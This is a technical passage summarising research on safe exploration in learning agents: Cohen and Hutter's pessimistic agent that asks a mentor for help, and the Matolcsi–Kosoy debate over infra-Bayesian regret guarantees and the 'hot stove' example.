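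Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class that has never happened, they can set β high enough that the agent will never be the first to cause it, with a probability as close to 1 as they like. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance. The mentor might still cause it.

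In return, the agent may never find a policy better than the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter also cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their proofs assume that one of the agent's complete models is true. Including every semicomputable model makes this assumption very weak, but then the agent is impossible to run in practice.

Their guarantee addresses a problem that low regret doesn't. In the experiment with the trap, an agent that treated "safe" and "risky" as separate models and chose between them optimistically would keep taking the higher-reward option until a catastrophe happened. Over a million rounds, a single loss of 1,000 would hardly affect its average reward, but if the catastrophe destroyed the agent, it would have no later rounds to make up for the loss. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes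 that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what to do when actions can have irreversible consequences.

### The hot stove

David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* raises a different problem. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but has no model of anything else, so it expects everything else to go as badly as possible. If the rain then stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, it is doing much better than its models guaranteed, so it could touch the stove and still have no regret.

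Kosoy's reply to Matolcsi includes a simple version of this. On each round, the agent sees either a good observation, with a loss of 0, or a bad one, with a loss of 1. It then chooses between a sensible action, which adds nothing to the loss, and a foolish one, which adds 0.1. If the agent has only the vacuous model, the worst case is a bad observation every time, with a loss of 1 a round. Suppose the agent takes the foolish action after each good observation and the sensible action after each bad one. An adversary would still show only bad observations, because a good observation followed by the foolish action gives a loss of only 0.1. This policy is therefore optimal in the worst case. But if half of the observations are good regardless of what the agent does, the policy adds an average of 0.05 to the agent's loss each round.

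Matolcsi considers adding models such as "the stove always burns, and everything else causes an average loss of at most 0.5". If this limit applies to the expected loss on every round, adding such a model solves the problem in the example. The sensible action then guarantees a loss of at most 0.5 a round, while the foolish habit can lose 0.55, so an agent with low regret can't keep the habit.

Matolcsi doubts that this works in general, because the average has to cover some period. If good and bad observations come in longer and longer runs, the environment eventually violates every limit on the average over a fixed number of rounds. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on how long that life is, and the theory can't allow this in general. Suppose a hypothesis says that the stove can burn the agent in at most half the rounds of its life, and that once that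 limit is reached, any further touch turns things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending half of its life touching the stove.

The hindsight benchmark avoids the problem in this example. If the observations don't depend on the agent's actions, always taking the sensible action would have lost 0.05 less per round, so an algorithm with low regret against the best fixed action can't keep taking the foolish one. The benchmark doesn't help in tasks where no algorithm can achieve low regret in hindsight.

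Kosoy first replied that the agent might touch the stove to explore. Early experiments with chemicals may also have looked foolish, but they led to fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring, and that good weather shouldn't make it disregard what it had learned about the stove. Kosoy agreed that a regret bound alone doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis made that look useful.

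Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement that would rule out the habit. One idea was to require that a policy remain optimal when a little noise affects the environment. With the vacuous model, this leaves only the sensible action. But under a sharper model, the foolish action might make good observations more likely. Both models can be true at once, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough list of models may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit.

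Matolcsi and Kosoy also disagree about whether there is a list of models that would explain most of the good things that happen to the agent and still be small enough for the agent to use. Matolcsi is skeptical that theory can settle what a realistic list would contain. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that such a list exists, and points to deep learning, where simple algorithms do well across many fields.
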